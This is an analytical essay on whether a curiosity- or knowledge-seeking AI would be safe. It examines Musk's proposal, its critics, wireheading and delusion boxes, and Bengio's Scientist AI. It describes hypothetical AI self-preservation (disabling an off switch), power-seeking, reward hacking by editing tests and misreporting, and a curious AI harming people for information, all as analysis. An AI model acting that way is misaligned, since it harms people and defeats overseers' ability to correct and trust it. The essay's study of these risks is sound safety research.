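Schmidhuber also expects curious machines to take an interest in people, but he does not expect it to last. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he says that AIs will be "super interested in us" as long as they do not understand life and civilization. Later, he says, they will care mostly about one another and move into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight than on Earth. He makes the same forecast in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, adding that anybody loses interest in things once they understand them.

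In Schmidhuber's theory, a machine gets no reward from what it has finished learning, so it would lose interest in humans once it understood them. Musk's argument for safety depends on that interest continuing, whereas Schmidhuber relies on the machine being far away and indifferent to humans after the interest ends.

As evidence that indifference is harmless, he points out that people are much smarter than frogs, yet there are plenty of frogs. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* he makes the same point about ants, which together still weigh about as much as humanity. But he concedes to The Hindu that people have accidentally exterminated many species, including some they never knew existed. The survival of ants and frogs as groups is also a low standard, because a builder who has nothing against ants will still pour concrete over a nest.

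Schmidhuber replies that conflict arises between those who share goals, and that AIs will have little reason to compete with us. This is plausible for machines that have already left Earth, but before then they would need the same land, metal and electricity that people use.

### What the claim has to show

The information-seeking agent of 2013 scores a plan by the bits it expects to learn. Its formula has no term for people, so they are reliably safe only if every plan that harms them teaches less than the best plan that doesn't:

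$$\max_{\pi\in S}V_I(\pi)\;>\;\max_{\pi\notin S}V_I(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan, $V_I(\pi)$ is its expected information gain, and $S$ is the set of plans that leave people unharmed. Musk compares one plan in $S$, watching humanity develop, with one plan outside it that leaves a planet of rocks. He may well be right that the first yields more information, but the inequality holds only if a plan in $S$ also beats every other harmful plan. Mowshowitz objects that Musk compares humanity only with trivial alternatives.

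Patel objected in the interview that people may be more interesting than rocks, but not more interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that more copies of the same robot would add little. Patel replied that the AI could build a million varieties of robot, and Mowshowitz makes the same point. Alexander asks what happens if, after a thousand years of studying people, the AI finds intelligent lizards more interesting.

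Musk could have found a better answer in the 2011 theory than the one he used. An ideal agent learns nothing from an observation it has programmed itself. It would likewise learn little from a creature it had designed, because it could calculate what the creature would do. People, like other evolved things, are evidence about a history the agent did not create, so a universal agent could learn more from them than from things it had made. A real system has limited computing power and could still be surprised by its own inventions, so this advantage would be smaller.

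### Studying people without sparing them

Even if a curious AI found people more interesting than the alternatives, it might still harm them. Alexander objects that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and this is rarely good for the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or it might keep people in tanks and poke at them.

A small example shows how this can follow from the formula. A machine studying a village of 1,000 people is trying to identify which of 16 equally likely mechanisms governs some process in the human brain. Watching the villagers can only narrow the mechanisms down to four, which yields 2 bits of information, but dissecting one living brain identifies the right one and yields all 4 bits. The villagers' future behavior would provide another 1,000 bits. Because the villagers resemble one another, losing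 any one of them would reduce that total by only half a bit.

| Plan | About the brain | From watching the village | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch everyone | 2 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,002 bits |
| Dissect one person, watch the rest | 4 bits | 999.5 bits | 1,003.5 bits |
| Dissect everyone | 4 bits | 0 | 4 bits |

Musk's argument correctly rules out the last plan, but the machine chooses the middle one. It has a reason to preserve a population for the information the population carries, but it has a reason to preserve each member only to the extent that this member could teach it something the others couldn't. If a harmless scanner could answer the same question, the machine would not need the knife, but it would prefer the scanner only if using it took fewer resources or left more to learn.

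The example assumes that people have to be alive and free to be informative. Alexander thinks a superintelligence would more likely scan everyone, vaporize the originals and run simplified simulations of them. An ideal agent with a complete scan, the relevant laws of nature and unlimited computing power could work out everything the people would have done, apart from random events, so it would have nothing left to learn from the originals. A real scan would miss things, so people would keep some value as specimens, but they would lose it as the machine's instruments improved.

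Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach the same conclusion by considering efficiency. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence that cared most about truth would kill people, because keeping them happy, healthy and free is an inefficient way to find truths. They do not calculate this, and the conclusion depends on how much the machine could learn by using the same matter and energy in other ways, which nobody knows. The burden of proof still seems to fall on Musk, since his plan requires that keeping people free yield more truth than any alternative.

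### How long the interest lasts

Researchers have sometimes built colonies of contented, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Alexander points out that once they had found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns. Schmidhuber agrees with Musk's critics on this premise.

A different definition of curiosity doesn't obviously help. The information-seeking agent would value people only until it had learned the patterns in their behavior, because anything still unpredictable about them would then be noise. The entropy-seeking agent of 2011 would keep valuing people, but it would value the static on a detuned television more. Alexander makes a similar point without formulas, noting that people are more complex than moon rocks and random noise is more complex than people. He suspects that under most formal definitions of curiosity, some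 similarly dull object would score higher than anything a person would want to look at.

The machine may also find the wrong things about people interesting. In Alexander's example, it grows a trillion fingers in vats because human fingerprints turn out to be complex and unpredictable, and it feeds everybody sludge because human food can be explained by a few taste receptors.

Musk's case is least weak on the time scale. A machine might need a very long time to learn about eight billion people who keep inventing things, and it would have a reason to keep them around until it finished. Nobody knows how long that would be. The machine could also speed up its learning, and the experiments in the village are one way to do that.

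### Whether anyone could install the goal

All of this assumes that the machine has the intended goal. Alexander considers that assumption the larger problem. Engineers shape an AI by rewarding some behavior and punishing the rest, and many different goals are consistent with the same rewards.

Suppose trainers reward an AI whenever it acts curious, and it uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It might have learned to value discovery, or it might have learned to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. In the second case, once it was powerful enough, it could get what it wanted by emptying the solar system of atoms. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the easiest way to answer Musk's question of where humanity will go is to make the answer "nowhere."

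These two examples do not work against a true knowledge-seeker, whose goal is to learn, because it would learn nothing from an emptiness it had planned. Predicting everything is a different goal, as Orseau had warned. But the two goals look the same while the machine is exploring Guatemala, so Alexander's point about training stands. He also thinks that narrowly missing the intended goal would be unusually bad for people, since the goals closest to benign curiosity include an interest in vivisection.

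Yudkowsky and Soares cite Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations when xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Musk said that the problem lay deeper in the model and that changing the instructions had not fixed it. He planned to train new versions on cleaner data. The episode is good evidence that telling a model to be truthful does not make it truthful, but it is weaker evidence about curiosity, because an instruction to a chatbot is very different from a trained desire to understand the universe.

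Patel raised reward hacking. A model might delete a test and report that its program passed, and later models might design rocket engines that no human can check. Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier", because a badly designed rocket blows up. This helps with claims about rockets but, as Patel said, an AI can respect the laws of physics and still lie to people about what it has done. Patel also observed that Soviet and Nazi scientists made real discoveries, so being truthful about physics did not give them good values. Musk answered that scientists who cannot escape a system will do their physics inside it. Mowshowitz finds that discouraging because Musk is conceding that truth-seekers will work for anyone.

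Alexander also argues that the owner of an obedient AI could correct mistakes that the owner of a maximally curious AI could not. The owner of an obedient AI can order it to be curious, then order it to stop if it starts cutting people open. Alexander grants that Musk does not want to be a dictator, but Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal, and he would be unable to change it later.

### What a knowledge-seeker needs

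The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that machines with very different goals would want some of the same things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps that goal and gains resources. Researchers call these instrumental goals because the agent wants them as a means to something else.

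Musk has remarked that one has to exist in order to understand the universe. He treats this as good news because it gives the AI a reason to preserve intelligence, but it also gives the AI a reason to protect itself from its owners. If a machine expects to learn 1,000 more bits and there is a 5 percent chance that someone will switch it off first, its expected loss is 50 bits. It would disable the switch if doing so meant giving up fewer than 50 bits of learning.

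Results on the formal agents mostly support this. The 2011 knowledge-seeker protects its code, and the 2013 agent avoids inescapable traps, which include being switched off permanently. Interference such as a rule against certain experiments removes some of the agent's possible plans. If the rule itself teaches the agent nothing, the best remaining plan can be no better for the agent than the best plan without the rule.

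Whether a curious AI would seek resources is less clear, because the formal agents receive observations of a fixed size. An agent that gets 1,000 bits per step for a million steps can learn at most a billion bits, however much matter it controls. It can still make each observation more informative, for instance by having a thousand telescopes feed one screen, so it has a motive to acquire instruments. It has no motive to acquire computers for its own thinking, since its computing power is already unlimited. A real machine would have reason to acquire both instruments and computers. In Alexander's example, a curious superintelligence ends up taking the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

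*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) goes further and argues that power-seeking in universal agents comes from curiosity as well as from the pursuit of reward. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes later. If four actions lead to four different observations, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. If they all lead to the same observation, it has none. Hayashi and Takahashi study a variant of AIXI that still maximizes reward, so their argument does not directly cover an agent that seeks only knowledge.

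An agent can also gain knowledge without gaining power. A prisoner with a good telescope could learn astronomy for a lifetime without being able to affect anything outside the cell. But a curious agent needs power when it can answer a question only by acting, which is often the case for questions about what people would do under extreme conditions. Cohen and colleagues had already proved that agents guaranteed to explore thoroughly will eventually cause any disaster that stays within their reach.

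### What can be said for the proposal

Musk's claim that destruction loses information is sound but limited. It is stronger when the agent doesn't know what it will want to find out later, because a living population can answer questions that no one has thought to ask yet.

A curious machine might also lose little by sparing people. Schmidhuber estimates that leaving Earth its sunlight would deprive a machine in space of about one billionth of the available energy. If what the machine could learn were proportional to its energy, and it expected to learn a trillion bits in all, it would give up 1,000 bits by sparing people. Eight billion people could probably teach it at least that much. But the calculation favors Musk's claim, because it assumes that the machine can already reach all that energy and hasn't learned those 1,000 bits from a scan.

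An AI that preserved humanity out of curiosity would not necessarily give people good lives. Musk promises an age of plenty, and Alexander asks why a maximally curious AI would provide one. When Patel noted that people try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to expand, Musk replied that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. This comparison has the same weakness, because wild chimpanzees are endangered and laboratories experimented on captive ones for decades. People protected chimpanzees largely because they cared about the animals, and scientific curiosity motivated the experiments as well as the reserves.

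The more promising defense is that curiosity could be one of an AI's several values. Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI but denies that it can be "the whole alignment strategy". Musk sometimes seems to agree. He told The Economist that an AI should have good values, care about humanity and want people to prosper, and told Patel that he would remind Grok to "expand human consciousness."

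In the village, the machine gains 1.5 bits by dissecting someone, so a penalty of more than 1.5 bits for each person harmed would stop it. Preventing an experiment that yielded 10,000 bits for one life would take a penalty of more than 10,000 bits. An absolute ban on harm removes the need to set a penalty, but the designers must define harm and get the machine to respect the ban. Musk had hoped that curiosity would make it unnecessary to write down what people value. A curious machine with such a ban may be worth having, but its safety would come from the ban.

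### Scientist AI: understanding without a drive to act

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also wants an AI that understands the world, but he wants it to have no goals. His proposal, which he calls Scientist AI, became the main project of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025. He explained it to Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in April 2026.

A Scientist AI would learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, whereas today's language models learn to continue a text as a person might. It would train on mostly the same data, but with labels that separate facts, such as proofs and measurements, from reports of what somebody said. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model learns that people write this. The Scientist AI would have to find the best explanation of why they write it, which is that they hold a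 false belief. It would give each answer as a probability, with a measure of how far to trust it.

Bengio compares Scientist AI to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. Like Solomonoff induction, Scientist AI predicts without acting. If asked about the village, it could report that a dissection would yield 2 more bits about the brain than watching would, but it would have no reason to seek them. People would decide which experiments to run, much as they do in the designs where a trusted mentor explores for the machine.

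Ring and Orseau's prediction agent was one of those that blinded themselves. It chose its actions in order to be right, whereas a predictor that only learns from a fixed body of data can't make its forecasts easier by changing the world. That protection would weaken if engineers later trained the predictor on the outcomes of forecasts that people had read and acted on, because some predictions help make themselves true.

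Bengio's first use for the predictor is as a guardrail. Before another AI carries out an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the system blocks the action if that probability is too high. The predictor doesn't need any goals to do this, but its estimates of harm must be accurate, which is hard when the action is unlike anything in its data.

Companies want agents, however, and Bengio has extended the design to provide them. The extended system uses the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to both achieve a user's goal and meet a safety goal, then chooses an action based on those estimates. He believes the mathematical guarantees still apply, but told Wiblin in April that he had not yet published the mathematics. He also said the guarantees would cover harm an AI does of its own accord, not harm that people use it to do.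 Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would work in practice or be ready in time. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions.

The extension also restores the choice among actions that the original design left out. If such an agent is given the goal of learning as much as possible, it will rank the experiments in the village as any knowledge-seeker would, and only the safety goal will protect the villagers from the experiment in the middle row of the table.

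## Why the safety argument did not travel with the method

The researchers who revived curiosity in deep reinforcement learning in 2016 and 2017 seem never to have taken up the safety argument for knowledge-seeking agents. They built mostly on visit counts and on Schmidhuber's work of the 1990s, both of which are older than the delusion box. Only one of the three earliest papers from this revival cites a knowledge-seeking agent, and it does so for a result about exploration.

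### What the curiosity papers cite

The VIME paper traces the use of information gain to the 1995 agent of Storck and colleagues, and names the 2011 planner of Sun and colleagues among the later steps. The curiosity module paper cites the same two works.

| Curiosity paper | Earlier work on curiosity that it cites | Use of Orseau's or Ring's work |
|---|---|---|
| VIME (2016) | Schmidhuber, Storck and colleagues, Sun and colleagues | None |
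| Pseudo-counts (2016) | Schmidhuber, VIME | The 2013 agent, for a result on optimal exploration |
| Curiosity module (2017) | Schmidhuber, Storck and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, VIME | None in its review of earlier research |

The argument about self-delusion appeared in the same volume as Sun and colleagues' paper, the proceedings of the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. Orseau and Ring's two papers fill the first twenty pages, and Sun and colleagues' paper starts on page 41. This is evidence that the two literatures were close, but weaker evidence of who read what, since researchers usually download single papers.

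Newcomers looking for an overview would not have found the argument either. The VIME and curiosity-module papers refer readers who want a fuller account of curiosity to a review by Schmidhuber covering 1990 to 2010 and to surveys by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues from the late 2000s. All of these predate the delusion box, so a student could read them all and learn several ways to build a curious machine without learning that one kind had been proposed as an answer to wireheading.

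The pseudo-count paper is the exception. It cites the 2013 agent for its result on optimal exploration, and adds that, apart from this work, theoretical guarantees for exploration in worlds too large to tabulate had only recently begun to appear. It also thanks Orseau for feedback on drafts. This connects the two literatures, but only through the theory of exploration, and the paper does not cite Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper.

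Theorists also treated knowledge-seeking as part of the study of exploration. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, mentions knowledge-seeking agents in a passage on exploration, next to a 2016 agent that used intrinsic motivation to score points in Montezuma's Revenge, and discusses wireheading under a separate heading. Anyone who learned about knowledge-seeking from that passage would have taken it for a theory of how to explore.

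### What Orseau told engineers

The two groups met, which counts against the explanation that they simply read different work. In August 2013, 38 researchers spent most of a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science seminars, for an event that was also that year's European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning. Orseau was one of the three organizers.

*Reinforcement Learning*, the report on the seminar by Auer, Hutter and Orseau (2013), lists David Silver and Joel Veness among the participants. Both later co-wrote the 2015 paper on DQN, the game-playing network to which engineers added pseudo-counts. Doina Precup, who had co-written a 2012 paper on curiosity that the VIME paper cites, also attended. Richard Sutton, whose textbook the VIME paper also cites, gave a talk the day before Orseau's. So at least some of the people who shaped deep reinforcement learning could have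 heard about knowledge-seeking agents from Orseau, their inventor.

Orseau gave two talks that Wednesday, one of them on knowledge-seeking agents. His summary of that talk starts with AIXI's failure to explore its whole environment. It lists the 2013 agent's strengths as an explorer, such as ignoring noise and avoiding traps, but does not mention the delusion box.

Orseau discussed that subject in his other talk, on making the theory of agents more realistic. In the talk's summary, he wrote that a robot whose owner rewards it by remote control "should by all means try to get hold of this remote control." He described such problems as usually minor, though they can become severe for very intelligent agents. His remedy in the summary is a new definition of intelligence in which the world itself computes the agent, and he does not mention knowledge-seeking there.

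These summaries are a paragraph or two long, and Orseau may well have connected the subjects when he spoke. But an engineer who relied on the summaries would have learned about a good theoretical explorer and, separately, about a problem for future machines. Nothing in them suggests that the explorer was once meant to solve the problem. Ring, who made the 2011 argument with Orseau, spoke at the seminar about continual learning.

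A month later, Orseau made the connection immediately, because Muehlhauser opened their interview by asking why the knowledge agent does not wirehead. The difference was probably the audience. Muehlhauser ran an institute concerned with AI risk, while Auer and colleagues describe a field that wanted its methods to work on robots and in industry.

The groups met, and at least one group of engineers asked Orseau to comment on a draft, so they did not read entirely separate work. But the reference lists and summaries show that the engineers knew the knowledge-seeking agent as a contribution to exploration. That Orseau's way of presenting it contributed to this result is an inference, though a modest one, since the alternative is that the engineers heard the safety argument and left no trace of it.

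Orseau told Muehlhauser why applied researchers might pass over part of his work. He said the attempt to place the agent's mind inside its world was probably not very relevant to applied machine learning but very important for artificial general intelligence. He did not say this about knowledge-seeking itself, but the delusion box is part of that attempt because it starts from the fact that a machine can tamper with its own inputs.

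Orseau also took part in a series of interviews about danger from AI, and LessWrong lists him in a batch of ten respondents. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the series to 2011–2013 and gives the latest set of questions that its creator, Alexander Kruel, put to experts. The questions cover when human-level AI will arrive, how fast it might improve itself, how likely it is to cause extinction and how much research the risks deserve. None of them is about what goal a machine should have, so respondents had no particular reason to bring up knowledge-seeking.

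The series gives some idea of how remote the subject seemed. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* summarizes 37 of the interviews and reports that most respondents found extinction through human-level AI implausible. Among the twenty who gave full forecasts, the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2035. William Uther, who later attended the Dagstuhl seminar, thought it unlikely that machines would run amok. AI Impacts does not quote Orseau's answer.

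### Games with no wire to seize

In an ordinary Atari game, the player can't alter the screen image before receiving it. An agent that would delude itself given the chance can therefore play identically to one that never would, and get the same score. If this is why the engineers ignored self-delusion, they will probably keep ignoring it until they test agents that can alter their own inputs.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* noted in 2016 that learning algorithms usually had no access to their own internal workings, and predicted that wireheading would become a growing challenge as they became more capable. Leike also pointed out that an agent that loses at Atari can start again, so it can't make a mistake from which it never recovers, whereas a robot that drives off a cliff may have no second attempt. Tests on games therefore could not reveal the 2013 agent's resistance to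 false inputs or its caution about traps.

But the limits of Atari cannot explain why the theorists did not test a knowledge-seeking agent in a world where it could falsify its observations. They had the agents, the software and the motive to run that experiment in a simpler environment. By 2016, Everitt and Hutter had built a toy world with a corruptible sensor to test their own alternative. A year later, Aslanides published a browser demonstration meant to show that seizing the reward signal is, almost by definition, rational for a reward learner. The same software already included three knowledge-seeking agents. Setting up the experiment would have taken some work, but far less than training a network on two billion frames of a video game.

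The second half of the prediction has held up less well. Language models that write programs can sometimes edit the tests that grade them, and this greater access has revived interest in wireheading. Researchers now study such cheating closely, but the people who add curiosity bonuses to these models still do so to improve accuracy or variety, not to prevent wireheading.

There is at least one recent sign that the literatures are coming together. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026) concerns wireheading in agents with "homeostatic" rewards, which are highest when some internal quantity stays near a set level, as body temperature does. It cites the papers on pseudo-counts, the curiosity module and random network distillation alongside Everitt and Hutter's work on wireheading. Ten years earlier, the VIME paper cited nothing on wireheading.

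### A machine without an assignment

A pure knowledge-seeker cannot be told to win a game, drive a car or answer a customer. If that was the obstacle, we would expect engineers to have used curiosity only alongside some other reward, and they mostly did. But the designers of the curiosity module trained some agents on curiosity alone in 2017, and the large-scale study of 2018 was mainly about such agents. Even in that study, Burda and colleagues used game scores to judge how well curiosity worked.

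Among the theorists, Hibbard had objected in writing by November 2011 that the agent's goal was too specialized. The explanation for the engineers has to be inferred from what they built, since none of them wrote that they had considered a pure knowledge-seeker and found it useless.

The need for an assignment also explains why the safety argument would not have survived the move intact. Suppose an agent earns an average task reward of $\bar r$ by honest work, out of a possible 1, and can use a delusion box to show itself the full reward. Let $\beta$ be the weight on curiosity and $\Delta$ the curiosity bonus it gives up at each step by using the box. Once it knows how the box works, honest work pays better only if

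$$\beta\,\Delta>1-\bar r.$$

With $\bar r$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.3, the agent avoids the box only if using it would reduce its curiosity by more than 1.67 units per step. A box that changes only the reward leaves the camera untouched, so the agent can go on exploring as before. Then $\Delta$ is zero, and no weight on curiosity, however large, keeps the agent from using the box.

So the step that made curiosity useful to engineers also removed the protection. This is a good reason for an engineer not to repeat Ring and Orseau's claim about an agent with a task, but it does not apply to the experiments on curiosity alone, in which the agents had no task reward to fake. Burda and colleagues described how such agents could reward themselves by causing randomness, and treated this as a difficulty for exploration. Orseau had conceded a similar problem in 2013.

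### Guarantees for an ideal reasoner

Engineers' agents approximated the ideal too roughly to keep its safety property, so the safety claim would have been wrong, but there is no sign that this is why nobody made it. VIME is the best case to check because it rewards something close to true information gain, and its designers knew the line of work that runs through Sun and colleagues. If doubts about approximation had held the claim back, the VIME paper should make a qualified version of it, or at least explain why it no longer applied, but it does neither.

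*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) discusses how far results about ideal agents apply to neural networks. It loosely compares the many effectively different settings a network can take to an ideal agent's hypotheses, and training, which favors some settings over others, to a prior. Everitt and Hutter also expect agents to approach ideal reasoning as they grow more intelligent, because better reasoning serves almost any goal. But today's networks update their beliefs imperfectly, and they warn against reading too much into results about ideal agents.

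The translation has a further gap for knowledge-seeking because DQN is "model-free," meaning it learns how much reward to expect from each action without building an explicit model of the world. Everitt and Hutter note that engineers often prefer such agents because they avoid the computation that planning requires. Orseau told Muehlhauser that some people call these methods "blind" because they choose actions without learning about their environment.

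A knowledge-seeker's score depends on its beliefs, and a purely model-free agent has no explicit beliefs to score. Engineers got around this by attaching a separate network or density model that computes a bonus, which the part of the system that chooses actions learns to collect as it would points. Ring and Orseau's argument used the fact that the 2011 design combined the agent's beliefs, plans and goal in one calculation. An agent that knows what a box will show gains nothing from looking through it. A model-free learner with a bonus attached can't foresee this, and may only discover that a source no longer offers anything new when the bonus falls.

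### What safety researchers asked for

The best-documented explanation is that safety researchers found the claim too weak. As we would expect in that case, they cited Ring and Orseau for the diagnosis but passed over the remedy and said why. Hibbard repeated his complaint in his book and also asked for goals that would avoid harm. Knowledge-seeking neither resolved his complaint nor provided such goals.

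Everitt and Hutter cite Ring and Orseau for the danger that an agent will short-circuit its reward signal. They treat it as an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. What they want from a solution is an agent that only strives to help people achieve their own goals. They express the distance from this ideal as

$$\text{misalignment}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\dot u-\tilde u|\,\big],$$

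where $\dot u$ is how much the designer values a course of events and $\tilde u$ is how much the agent values it. The average runs over what the agent's behavior actually leads to. Both scales have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, so that neither side can look better or worse merely by using larger numbers.

Suppose an agent and people each rate every outcome as either 1 or −1, with equal probability. Misalignment is 0 if they always agree and 2 if they always disagree. If a knowledge-seeker's discoveries are unrelated to what people want, the two ratings differ half the time, and misalignment is 1. An agent with perfectly accurate observations can still have a misalignment anywhere from 0 to 2, so freedom from self-delusion could not satisfy researchers who had adopted this standard.

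The same report borrows an example from Yudkowsky of a goal that goes wrong, in which a single happy experience repeats everywhere until the end of the universe. Such a universe contains happiness but no variety or growth. A knowledge-seeker would find it worthless, since there would be nothing to learn from the repetitions. But a knowledge-seeker would be just as content with endless variety and no happiness, so its goal leaves out happiness instead of variety.

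Hibbard had set the remedy aside by the end of 2011, more than four years before VIME and pseudo-counts. When engineers took up curiosity, they received the agent as a theory of exploration. By then the people most concerned with wireheading were working on other answers, and nobody who knew the agent as a safety proposal was still recommending it. Together, these two circumstances seem to explain more than any one account of the engineers' motives. The first is based on what the engineers cited and the second on what Hibbard wrote, but it is an inference that the lack of advocates made a difference.

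Lack of contact was not the reason at that stage either. By 2018 Everitt was at DeepMind, whose researchers had developed pseudo-counts, and his report with Hutter lists delusion boxes among the standard criticisms of reinforcement learning. Researchers at one of the main centers of deep reinforcement learning therefore knew of the problem two years before Agent57, but had not adopted knowledge-seeking as a remedy.

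Hayashi and Takahashi argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that curiosity can itself lead to power-seeking, which makes the remedy look even weaker. But their paper dates from 2025, so it cannot explain choices made a decade earlier.

Orseau's own research also moved on to other questions. In 2012 he and Ring presented a framework that has no separate agent. The problem is instead to find the initial setting of the bits in a block of memory, on some computer in the world, that would lead to the best future. The designer chooses what "best" means, so the framework leaves open what goal a machine should have, which the design of the knowledge-seeking agent had fixed in advance. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the framework was closer to the real world, where a machine can copy itself across many computers and its code will face countless attempts at tampering.

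In 2016 Orseau and Stuart Armstrong published work on safely interruptible agents, which do not learn to prevent people from interrupting them. Two years later Everitt and Hutter thanked him for many discussions that helped shape their report on alignment. He was working on whether people can stop a machine, and a knowledge-seeking agent with plenty left to learn would resist being stopped. None of this shows that he gave up the claim that knowledge cannot be faked.
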